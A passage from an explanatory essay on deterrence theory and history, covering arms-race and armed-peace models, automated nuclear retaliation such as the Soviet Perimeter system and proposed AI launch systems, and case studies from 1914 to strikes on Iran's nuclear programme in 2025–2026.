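When both sides value the asset highly, the defender would fight for it anyway, but the challenger is hard to deter. Nuclear risk helps deter the challenger, so the defender can manage with a smaller army. When the asset matters less, the challenger is easy to deter but doubts that the defender would fight at all. Nuclear risk deepens that doubt, and the defender needs a larger army to overcome it. Schram suggests West Germany as an example of the first case and Cold War disputes outside Europe as examples of the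 second.

In Schram's model, nuclear risk makes wars rarer but can make them more violent. A state that expects to fight may use overwhelming force to finish before the war turns nuclear. Schram interprets the Soviet invasion of Hungary in November 1956 this way. About 30,000 troops surrounded Budapest and crushed the revolution in eight days, leaving little time for a confrontation with the West. In Powell's model, by contrast, greater nuclear risk always leads states to use less force.

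An attacker may launch a surprise attack if it thinks it can win before the nuclear risk builds up. The defender therefore needs forces that can prevent a quick victory, even if it relies on nuclear risk to make a longer war frightening. Schram's model leaves out disputes in which a state's survival is at stake, so it applies only loosely to total war. It also leaves out the Cuban missile crisis, where the nuclear risk arose without a conventional war, and only the defender can arm in the model.

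### Doomsday machines and Perimeter

Leaders may be reluctant to retaliate even when their strategy depends on it. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) recounts a 1972 Soviet exercise in which the country's leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million citizens and destroy 85 percent of industry. According to a general who was there, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button, and checked with his defence minister that it was only an exercise.

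States have tried to make retaliation more certain by giving lower-ranking officers authority to launch, or by making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon. In both cases someone must still decide to retaliate. A doomsday machine would remove that decision. It is an imaginary device that detects a nuclear attack and automatically destroys the attacker, with no way for anyone to stop it. The American strategist Herman Kahn discussed the idea in 1960, and Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* made it famous four years later. Such a machine would solve the renegotiation problem completely, because after the attack the victim would have nothing left to bargain away.

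A doomsday machine deters a rival only if the rival knows about it beforehand and believes that nobody can turn it off. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built one but has not yet announced it when a rogue American general sends his bombers. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) takes its title from Strangelove's complaint about this secrecy and applies the complaint to a real Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand.

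Soviet designers conceived Perimeter in the 1970s so that a sudden attack on the leadership would not paralyse the country's nuclear forces. Blair (1993) described a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The test rehearsed retaliation after the leadership's death, though the launches looked routine. In Blair's account, the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if an attack killed the top commanders or cut them off.

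In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, the Soviet Perimeter system preserved the ability to retaliate but left the decision to a person, who might have refused. Once switched on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to a more junior officer in a protected bunker.

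Perimeter was also secret, so it could do little to deter people who had never heard of it. It may have been more useful to the Soviet leaders. If they trusted it to work after their deaths, they had less need to launch quickly on a doubtful warning.

### Handing the decision to AI

In 2019 the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States might need its own AI-based automated response system. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles left leaders too little time to respond to a first strike. Most specialists, including some who expect AI to improve early warning, want a human to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China, France, Britain and the United States have all committed to limiting automation in this area.

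Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he does not mention nuclear weapons. In the others he threatens to launch at least one at Britain or another European country if NATO ignores the warning. These versions differ in whether Putin keeps control of the launch or an AI system launches automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

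An open nuclear threat changed people's views whether Putin or an automated system controlled the launch. In the first experiment, with 800 adults, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. The effect of automation was less consistent. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from those to the threat under Putin's control.

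| Participants | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Expected risk of accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 adults, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear difference | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

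For the second and third experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. This made the two threats more alike, so the remaining differences in how people responded are more convincing. The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 percent when Putin controlled the launch and 39.1 percent when a machine did, but they were less willing to defy the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates for the machine, since nobody can reason with a computer, or may have found backing down easier to explain to voters.

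These results do not show that automation can protect a state from surprise attack. In the story, Russia was the aggressor and used the threat to keep what it had seized. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find this harder to prove, because a rival could suspect that the system did not exist or that someone could still stop it.

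The main objection is that automation makes a threat more credible but also raises the risk of accident. Suppose a machine cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, but has a 0.5 percent chance each year of launching by mistake. The total yearly risk rises from 0.5 to about 0.6 percent. The machine would make its owner safer only if its error rate were below about 0.4 percent a year, and engineers have almost no data from real nuclear wars to test it on. Early-warning systems have given false alarms before, and an enemy might hack the machine. In one war game that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, 11 to 21 percent of teams that could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command launched a nuclear attack.

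Brinkmanship frightens a rival partly because it carries some risk of accident. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of a faulty machine could make the public more willing to give way. In their first experiment, however, both kinds of open nuclear threat also made people see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons.

An off switch would reduce the danger of a mistake, but it would again make the threat hard to believe, because the attacker would know in advance that both sides might want to use the switch after a real attack. Automation is also better suited to a single act of retaliation than to a total war lasting years. A machine can launch missiles after its government is dead, but a long war needs soldiers, workers and leaders who are willing to carry on.

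## How much arming an armed peace needs, and what uncertainty does to it

A state that hopes to deter attack with the prospect of a long war must pay in peacetime for the forces that would fight that war. The armed-peace model takes those forces as given. In other models, each state chooses how much to arm, and in some of them the cost of arming becomes a reason to go to war.

### Richardson's arms race

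The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described an arms race with two equations. If *x* is A's level of arms and *y* is B's,

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a state's arms grow. State A builds arms faster when B has more of them (*k* measures this fear) and more slowly when its own arms are already a burden (*α*). The constant *g* is A's grievance against B, and it is negative if A is content. The letters *l*, *β* and *h* play the same roles for B. The race settles if *αβ* is greater than *kl*, so that expense outweighs fear, and it can grow without limit if *kl* is greater.

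In both cases below, the two states start with no arms, *α* and *β* are 1, and grievance adds 10 units of arms a year on each side. The cases differ only in how strongly each state reacts to the other.

| Years | Each side's arms if *k* and *l* are 0.5 | Each side's arms if *k* and *l* are 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 224 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 2,948 |

The first race levels off at 20 units a side, while the second grows without limit. A race can do this even when neither state has a grievance. If *k* and *l* are 1.5 but goodwill takes away 10 units a year, two states that start with 25 units each will still race, although they would disarm if they started with 15. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

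Richardson tested the equations on the years before the First World War, and the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce his figures. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases, plotted against the total, fall almost exactly on a straight line, as the equations predict for a runaway race.

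That line rests on only four points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, adds that the same growth could come from arms lobbies inside each country, or from both alliances reacting to a third party. Later studies have found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit them from 1962, but the pattern broke down in the late 1990s, around the time both went nuclear.

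Richardson called his equations a description of what people would do if they did not stop to think. They leave out any weighing of costs against benefits and any decision to attack, so a runaway race could end in bankruptcy instead of war. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, counted only three great arms races, two of which had ended in war while the third was still going on. He thought these were too few cases for statistics. By then he had added a term for submission, because arms can intimidate a rival as well as provoke it.

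### Why equals may fight to save on arms

In the model in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007), two states decide at the same time in each period how much to spend on arms. Each then sees what the other has bought, and either may attack. A war ends the game. The victor takes part of the loser's wealth and never has to arm again.

In one example, each state has an income of 100 per period, and its chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined arms. The victor gains half the loser's future income, and the other half is lost. Both states value each period half as much as the one before, so all later periods together count for as much as the present one. The outcome depends on *c*, the further cost of war to each state.

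| Cost of war to each side (*c*) | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Above 50 | Neither arms, and peace lasts |
| Between 12.5 and 50 | Arms levels vary, and war breaks out sooner or later |
| Below 12.5 | Both spend 37.5 on arms and fight at once |

Above 50, even a disarmed neighbour is not worth conquering, because the prize is only 50.

When *c* is below 12.5, the two states fight even though they are equally strong and neither gains anything by surprise. Each arms heavily because it expects the other to. Staying at peace would then mean paying 37.5 for arms in every period, which would leave each with 62.5. War offers an even chance of an income of 150, worth 75, with no further need for an army. Fighting therefore saves each side 37.5 in future arms and costs it 25 in expected lost wealth, plus *c*, so war is cheaper if *c* is less than 12.5. Both would be much better off if neither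 armed, but a disarmed state would be worth attacking.

This quantifies Slantchev's point that peace may be expensive. A state cannot always make peace safer by arming more, because each increase that a rival has to match also raises the amount both would save by fighting.

### Doves, deterrents and hawks

In the middle range, no fixed level of arms can keep the peace forever. If both states are well armed and neither wants to attack, either can save a little money by trimming its forces, since the other would still rather avoid a costly war. But if both keep trimming, one of them will eventually do better by arming heavily and attacking.

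Jackson and Morelli show that states must then vary their arms in ways their rivals cannot predict. Doves arm lightly and are sometimes attacked, while hawks arm heavily and sometimes attack. Deterrents arm enough to discourage a hawk, which is more than they need against a dove. This mixture may describe one state's unpredictable choices or the differences among states.

A world of only doves and hawks would not last. If arming heavily pays against a dove, it pays even more against another hawk, because it also prevents a war. Every state would then become a hawk, and hawks facing only other hawks would start to trim their arsenals. Deterrents make being a hawk less profitable, which allows doves to persist.

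An example with the same incomes shows the effect. Suppose arms cost a dove 5, a deterrent 10 and a hawk 20, and *c* is 20. A hawk beats a dove nine times in ten. A deterrent would beat a dove, and a hawk would beat a deterrent, only six times in ten, too rarely to make an attack worthwhile.

| Case | Doves | Deterrents | Hawks | Chance of a dispute per period | Chance of war per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
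| As described | 40% | 55% | 5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hawks beat doves 95% of the time | 31% | 64% | 5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Half of all disputes end in a binding settlement | 40% | 52% | 8% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

A dispute here is a meeting between a hawk and a dove. In the second row, being a dove is more dangerous, so more states pay for a deterrent and war becomes rarer, though average spending on arms rises from 8.5 to 8.9. In the third row, doves can sometimes buy off a hawk. Wars become rarer, but there are more hawks and more disputes, and the states are no better off overall.

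Jackson and Morelli found a similar pattern in records from 1816 to 2000. Disputes per country and differences in armament between countries rose, while wars per country fell. They treat this only as suggestive, because the trends are noisy, the number of countries changed greatly, and negotiated settlements actually became less common.

Whether peace lasts depends heavily on the timing of decisions. In a 1993 model by Powell, states take turns to arm, so each must choose forces that can withstand the other's best reply, which leads to a stalemate and permanent peace. In Jackson and Morelli's model, a state can build up before its rival has time to respond, so war becomes possible. Their model also resets arms to zero in every period, which suits soldiers hired by the year better than missiles that last for decades.

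### How much is enough

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) also has two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. In this model, arms help a state deter attacks, take territory, and influence other disputed issues. A state that trims its forces therefore loses influence even if nobody attacks it, which discourages the steady trimming in Jackson and Morelli's model. The two states can still gain by limiting arms together, but only down to the level at which one of them would benefit from a sudden build-up and attack.

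A simplified calculation that leaves out the disputed issues shows how that minimum works. It uses Jackson and Morelli's incomes and odds, sets *c* at 20, and varies how much of the loser's income the victor can take.

| Share of the loser's income that the victor gains | Least each side must spend on arms to deter a build-up and attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 70% | 8.2 |
| 80% | 20.0 |
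| 90% | No level is enough |

At 80 percent, peace with 20 units of arms on each side leaves each state 80 per period, worth 160 in total. If one state instead spends 40 on arms and attacks, it wins two times in three, and the gamble is also worth 160. Attacking is worth more than peace if each side has only 15 units, because the victim is too weak, and also if each has 25, because arming uses up too much of what each state would keep in peace. When conquest is more rewarding still, these two problems overlap, and no amount of arming can keep the peace.

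In Fearon's model, a state also tends to arm more when its rival comes to value territory more. Fearon sees a parallel with the political scientist David Lake's description of democracies as "powerful pacifists", which have strong armed forces but little interest in conquest. A large army is therefore weak evidence that a state wants conquest.

Military technology also affects how much states must spend on arms to keep the peace. In Trager's model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small force is then enough to deter. Their welfare falls as attack becomes easier, reaches its lowest point when the attacker has a moderate advantage, and recovers somewhat when that advantage is very large.

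### Temptation and fear

All these states can see each other's arms and know what peace is worth. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models what happens when states are slightly unsure of that worth. The benefits of peace change from one period to the next, and each state has its own very accurate but imperfect estimate of them. Neither state knows the other's estimate exactly.

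Chassang and Padro i Miquel distinguish two motives for attack. The predatory motive is the gain from attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive motive is the gain from attacking a rival that is about to attack, instead of waiting to be attacked. If both states know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, because a state that expects peace has no attack to preempt.

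When states are slightly uncertain about the value of peace, both motives matter. Each state attacks if its estimate of that value falls below some cut-off. A state whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off thinks its rival's is equally likely to be above or below it, so it sees an even chance of being attacked, however accurate the estimates become. Between equals, peace survives only if the two motives add up to less than zero.

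In the next table, lasting peace is worth 100 to each of two equal states. The numbers are illustrative.

| Weapons | Value of attacking first | Value if both attack | Value of suffering a surprise attack | Predatory motive | Preemptive motive | Result under slight uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90 | 50 | 45 | −10 | 5 | Peace |
| Better guns | 85 | 45 | 20 | −15 | 25 | War |
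| Nuclear | 5 | 0 | −5 | −95 | 5 | Peace |

Better guns make every kind of war worse and weaken the temptation to attack, so with full information they would make peace safer. But they hurt an unprepared victim most, so a state that thinks it has an even chance of being attacked does better to strike (worth 65 on average) than to wait (worth 60). Nuclear weapons in this example leave so little for either side that it hardly matters who fires first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest this is one reason why nuclear weapons may have helped keep the Cold War peaceful while semi-automatic weapons fuelled civil wars in Africa. The nuclear result depends on both arsenals surviving a first strike. If one side could disarm the other, the last row would look much more like the second.

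Unequal strength can help keep the peace. Suppose one of the two states with better guns becomes far stronger. It would now get 95 by attacking first, 90 if both attacked and 85 if it suffered a surprise attack. The weaker state would get 20, 12 and 10 in the same cases. With full information, this inequality would only bring war closer, because the stronger state is more tempted to attack than before. Under uncertainty, it restores peace, because the stronger state has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker one has little to gain by striking early.

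In general, peace survives if the product of the two states' losses from breaking it exceeds the product of their preemptive motives. The equal states fail this test, since 15 × 15 is less than 25 × 25, while the unequal states pass it, since 5 × 80 is more than 5 × 2. The weaker state must still keep enough arms to make conquest unattractive. If attacking first were worth more than 100 to the stronger state, it would attack out of temptation alone.

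The threat of a long war deters attack, but by the same reasoning it also gives each side more reason to strike before the other does when the victim would only fall further behind. Chassang and Padro i Miquel consider outsiders who step in after some delay and impose a settlement. With full information, this always weakens deterrence, because it spares the attacker the worst of the war. Under uncertainty, it can help peace by reducing the motive to preempt. Suppose a settlement is worth 40 a year to each side, and a further year of war would be worth 30 to the side that struck first, 5 to its victim, and 20 to each if both had attacked. Replacing that year of war with the settlement makes attack more attractive by 10 but reduces the preemptive motive by 15, so it helps peace on balance. If the victim had recovered enough for the year of war to be worth 15 to it, the preemptive motive would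 fall by only 5, and ending the war early would harm peace on balance.

### When states cannot count each other's strength

A state can photograph missile silos and count warships. Kreps and colleagues point out that AI has few such visible signs because much of the progress lies in data, private code and closed computing clusters. Even a state that knew which model its rival had might misjudge what it could do. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, note that a model can do many tasks it would otherwise fail when it has more computing power to reason with, so testing it at one setting may be a poor guide to its abilities at another.

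None of the arming models includes AI, but it is reasonable to infer that AI makes their more dangerous versions more relevant. If rivals cannot see what AI adds to each other's forces, they are less likely to agree on what war or peace would bring, and the preemptive motive then matters. A state may also be able to improve its forces before anyone can respond. Secrecy weakens deterrence further in a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, which Jackson and Morelli describe. If nobody can see a state's arms, it can save the money and hope that its rivals assume it is well armed, so no level of arms can guarantee peace.

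More information could reduce the fear of a surprise attack, but it could also reveal that a rival is weak enough to conquer. Kreps argues in the same collection that fast, fairly open development would be safer than a long period of secrecy, because governments could follow one another's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. She acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secret.

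Another difference is that a state in a nuclear standoff can avoid the war by holding back, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) in which a state that waits may still suffer the catastrophe, because a rival's system could cause it. In that model, a worse catastrophe doesn't change how large the prize must be to justify moving first.

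## What past armed peaces and preventive strikes show

Past cases can test the armed-peace model only roughly. Historians must use plans, speeches and minutes to infer what leaders expected, and attacks that were deterred leave few records.

### Europe before 1914

By the summer of 1914, no two European great powers had fought each other for 43 years. They kept large standing armies and could multiply them within weeks by mobilising, that is, calling up reservists and sending them to the frontier by rail. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France with Russia, while Britain had looser ties to France and Russia, so an attack on one power threatened to bring in several. After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June, Austria-Hungary won Germany's support and declared war on Serbia a month later. Within another week, Germany, Russia, France and Britain were all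 at war.

The prospect of a general war may have failed to restrain the European powers in 1914 because they thought attack was easy and wars were short. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) calls this faith in attack a principal cause of the First World War. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger, but European officers went on praising attack. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, calculated that faster-firing guns favoured the attacker. If 2,000 men attacked 1,000, they would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders at one shot per man, and 10,000 more at ten shots per man. Foch did not account for the defenders shooting from trenches at men in the open.

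Historians now doubt that leaders generally expected a short war. Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, finds no such consensus among military or political leaders on any side. In the first months of the war, the British Admiralty ordered warships that could not enter service before mid-1915. The German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, kept his armies out of the Netherlands so that Germany could keep importing supplies through Dutch ports during a long war. Foch himself had written that modern wars would absorb all a nation's resources. Van Evera quotes many speeches and officers' boasts, while Morgan-Owen relies more on what governments prepared for, which is probably a better guide to what they believed.

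German commanders planned a quick offensive largely because they feared a long war, in which their enemies' larger populations and economies would give them the advantage. Alfred von Schlieffen, who designed the plan, was sure that Germany could beat France within a few weeks and then turn on Russia. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Moltke came to expect a long war whether or not the plan went ahead.

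In the armed-peace model, a state can believe the threat of a long war and still attack if it thinks its opening campaign might win before the threat can be carried out. In the safest of the four earlier cases, a surprise attack had an 18 percent chance of ending the war at once. A state that believed this chance was above about 28 percent would attack, even if it were certain that failure meant fighting until one side collapsed.

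### Fear of decline and fear of being late

Historians disagree about whether the governments of 1914 went to war mainly because they expected to grow weaker or because they feared that the other side would move first. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted to fight before Russia finished rearming in 1917. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was worried enough about Russia to question planting trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, describes Bethmann's policy in July 1914 as a calculated risk. Bethmann backed a local war in which Austria-Hungary could defeat Serbia, and accepted that it might become a war with Russia and France. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Marc Trachtenberg criticises Fischer's thesis, while Dale Copeland and Stephen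 Schuker find his critique interesting but flawed.

Van Evera puts more weight on the fear of mobilising late. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Governments also thought they could briefly hide their first preparations, and some did begin in secret. Mobilising meant war for Germany, partly because its plan required an immediate attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège. Van Evera concedes that direct evidence of leaders' motives is scarce.

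Fear of decline does not easily explain why both sides were willing to fight in 1914. If Russia was gaining on Germany, Russia should have preferred to wait. But according to an article on the political-science site Good Authority, all the major continental powers judged that year a particularly good one for a war. *Better Now Than Later* (Snyder 2014) treats this paradox as evidence of the limits of bargaining theory.

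The order of events suggests that the two fears mattered at different times. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary on 5 and 6 July, almost three weeks before Russia's first preparations to mobilise, so fear of an imminent attack can't explain that decision. In 1910 the head of the German foreign office had privately admitted that nobody else would start a war if Germany did not. Fear of being late better explains why diplomacy ran out of time at the end of July.

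### Pearl Harbor and October 1973

Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, hoping to fight a limited war. The United States had cut off its oil that summer, and Japan had reserves for about two years. Its leaders knew they could not conquer the United States. In November they adopted a plan to seize the oil of South-East Asia, defend a ring of Pacific islands, and wait for Germany to defeat Britain and for the Americans to lose the will to fight.

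The United States had moved its fleet to Hawaii in 1940 as a warning, but it had not threatened to fight Japan to the end. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor sank or damaged eight battleships, six of which later returned to service. It also united American opinion behind the long war that Japan had hoped to avoid. President Roosevelt publicly demanded unconditional surrender only in January 1943, more than a year after the attack. An earlier threat might not have deterred Japan, because its leaders thought that without war they would run out of oil or have to give up their conquests in China.

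Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 with limited aims. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the Sinai peninsula, and force the United States and the Soviet Union to take up the dispute. Israel had probably built nuclear weapons by then, but a threat to use them to defend the Sinai would have been hard to believe. Israeli intelligence expected Egypt to wait until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's air bases. Israel's leaders learned that the attack was coming only a few hours before it began, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused to strike first because she feared losing American support.

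Israel recovered within days of Egypt's surprise attack in October 1973 and had surrounded an Egyptian army by the time the fighting stopped, less than three weeks later. Egypt did not win the war, but the war helped bring about the negotiations through which it regained the whole Sinai by 1982. A country's ability to keep fighting after a surprise attack does little to deter an attacker who wants a short war and expects outsiders to end it.

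Sadat had reason to expect a settlement, since 64 percent of the wars counted by Leventoğlu and Slantchev ended short of total victory. In the earlier example of two states with 30 units each, an attacker that thinks the war will either stop after one battle or go on to the end must be about 93 percent sure of total war before it prefers peace. If it uses the historical rate of 36 percent, the attack is worth about 32.6 units, more than the 30 it already has, so it strikes.

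The count covers only wars that happened. If leaders avoid wars they expect to be fought to the end, most of the wars counted will be ones that looked likely to stop early. The figure is therefore a fair guide to what an attacker might expect, but a poor one to how well threats of total war deter attacks.

### The Cold War

Leventoğlu and Slantchev link their model to John Orme's finding that peace is most likely when the threat of costly conflict is greatest. The Cold War is the strongest case. By the late 1960s American planners wanted to be able to absorb a Soviet attack and still kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half its industry. The Soviet Union was acquiring the means to do similar harm to the United States. The two countries competed for four decades without openly fighting each other. Soviet pilots did fight American ones over Korea in the early 1950s, but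 in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew the pilots were Soviet and kept quiet, partly to avoid public pressure for a wider war.

Fear of a long war also restrained the United States when it was much the stronger nuclear power. In April 1950, less than a year after the first Soviet atomic test, the secret policy paper NSC-68 considered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. It judged that atomic bombing alone would not make Moscow surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It rejected an attack partly because it expected a long and difficult struggle, and partly on moral grounds. This is one of the closest historical matches to the armed-peace model because the threat came from the Soviet Union's large army and vast territory rather than its nuclear arsenal.

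Nuclear weapons have not prevented smaller wars between states that have them. Soviet and Chinese troops killed one another on their border in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999 and exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. All three conflicts stopped well short of total war.

The Cold War may have stayed peaceful for reasons other than nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that these weapons were essentially irrelevant, because both superpowers were fairly content with what they had won in 1945 and neither wanted to repeat the Second World War. He compared a conventional world war to a jump from a fifth-floor window and a nuclear one to a jump from the fiftieth floor, both of which anyone reasonably satisfied with life would avoid. His argument challenges nuclear deterrence but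 not deterrence by the prospect of total war, since it holds that the memory of a long conventional war restrained both sides. Its weakness is that memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Germany and Japan in the 1930s were far less satisfied with their position than the superpowers were after 1945, so contentment may have mattered as much as fear.

Arms control came too late to explain how the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other during the most dangerous years of the Cold War. The first treaties limiting their strategic weapons date from 1972, after the crises over Berlin and Cuba. These treaties may have made the later years safer.

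Luck is harder to rule out. There were false alarms, including a Soviet one in 1983, and some might have led to war if the people on duty had acted differently. Suppose nuclear war had a fixed chance of breaking out each year between the first Soviet test in 1949 and the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. The chance of avoiding war for all 42 years would have been 66 percent at an annual risk of 1 percent, 43 percent at 2 percent, and 12 percent at 5 percent. The record is therefore consistent with both a very safe peace and a fairly dangerous one. The difference matters over a longer period, because a risk of 2 percent a year adds up to an 87 percent chance of war within a century.

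The peace between Europe's great powers that ended in 1914 had lasted a year longer than those 42 years. In 1913, someone who judged armed peace by its record would have thought it very reliable.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union might help stop China, but Khrushchev was not interested. The following year Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that even a successful attack would probably put the Chinese plants out of action for only four or five years. He also thought a few Chinese bombs would not greatly change the balance of power, because American retaliation would still deter China from using them. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked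 attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. American intelligence had expected that bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack might have missed the plant that enriched it.

Other governments did attack. The table shows what their attacks achieved.

| Target | Attack | Immediate damage | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq | Israeli air strike, 1981 | A reactor that had not begun operating | A larger, secret programme to enrich uranium |
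| Al-Kibar, Syria | Israeli air strike, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Natanz, Iran | Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | A delay of months, or perhaps two years |
| Several sites in Iran | Israeli and American strikes, June 2025 | Most known enrichment capacity | No repairs seen, but the uranium is unaccounted for |
| Several sites in Iran | American and Israeli strikes, from February 2026 | Further damage | An unfinished war |

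The attack on Osirak is often cited as a success because Iraq never built a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material and that Iraq's weapons effort was half-hearted until the attack. Saddam Hussein then secretly put thousands of people to work on enrichment. Iraq may have been only a few years from a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Defenders of the strike reply that a working reactor would have given Iraq a second route to the bomb by 1991.

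Syria was less able to rebuild because North Korea had helped to build its reactor and it had few experts of its own. After the strike, Israel said nothing officially until 2018, and Syria denied that there had been a reactor at all. This made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate.

The Stuxnet worm changed the speed of Iran's uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, so the engineers saw machines fail without knowing why. Journalists later traced the worm to the United States and Israel, which never publicly admitted responsibility. Iran replaced the broken machines and did not respond with military force, and its stock of enriched uranium continued to grow.

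### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The strikes of June 2025 did much more damage than Stuxnet. Israel began bombing on 13 June, the United States joined nine days later, and the war lasted 12 days. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* describes the effect on each stage of making a bomb. The attacks probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges operating at Natanz and Fordow. They also destroyed Iran's only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges need, and Israel killed between 11 and 20 nuclear scientists. But almost 4,000 more centrifuges that were not running may have survived. Iran also had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Most of that uranium is probably buried at Isfahan.

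The attacks also made the programme harder to monitor. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) should normally verify such uranium every month, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), but Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June but still don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

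American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026 without reaching a deal. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, 2026).

Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) sets out both the preventive and the preemptive reasons American leaders gave for the war with Iran. President Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, although most experts thought it was years away from one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Iran was building up missiles and drones to shield its nuclear programme, which would have made a later attack harder. He also said Israel was about to strike and Iran would have retaliated against the United States, so Washington had to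 act first. In October the head of the IAEA said his agency had seen no repairs at the damaged sites since June 2025. That weakens the case that Iran was rushing to rebuild, but inspectors could not rule out work elsewhere.

The 2026 war seems to have delayed Iran's nuclear programme less than the 2025 war did. The European Council on Foreign Relations judged that the 2025 strikes did more damage to the programme, according to Darik News' *Унищожена ли е ядрената програма на Иран*. Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes* notes that after three months of fighting in 2026, the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment of the programme.

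Iran had long threatened to answer an attack by firing missiles and closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The 12-day war may have made that threat less believable by giving Iran's enemies reason to expect another short war. In the next war Iran did close the strait, and more than nine months later there was still no settlement. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* describes an American blockade of Iranian ports, continuing attacks on shipping, and Iran's refusal to reopen the strait until its enemies met seven conditions.

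### Why the targets had no nuclear weapons

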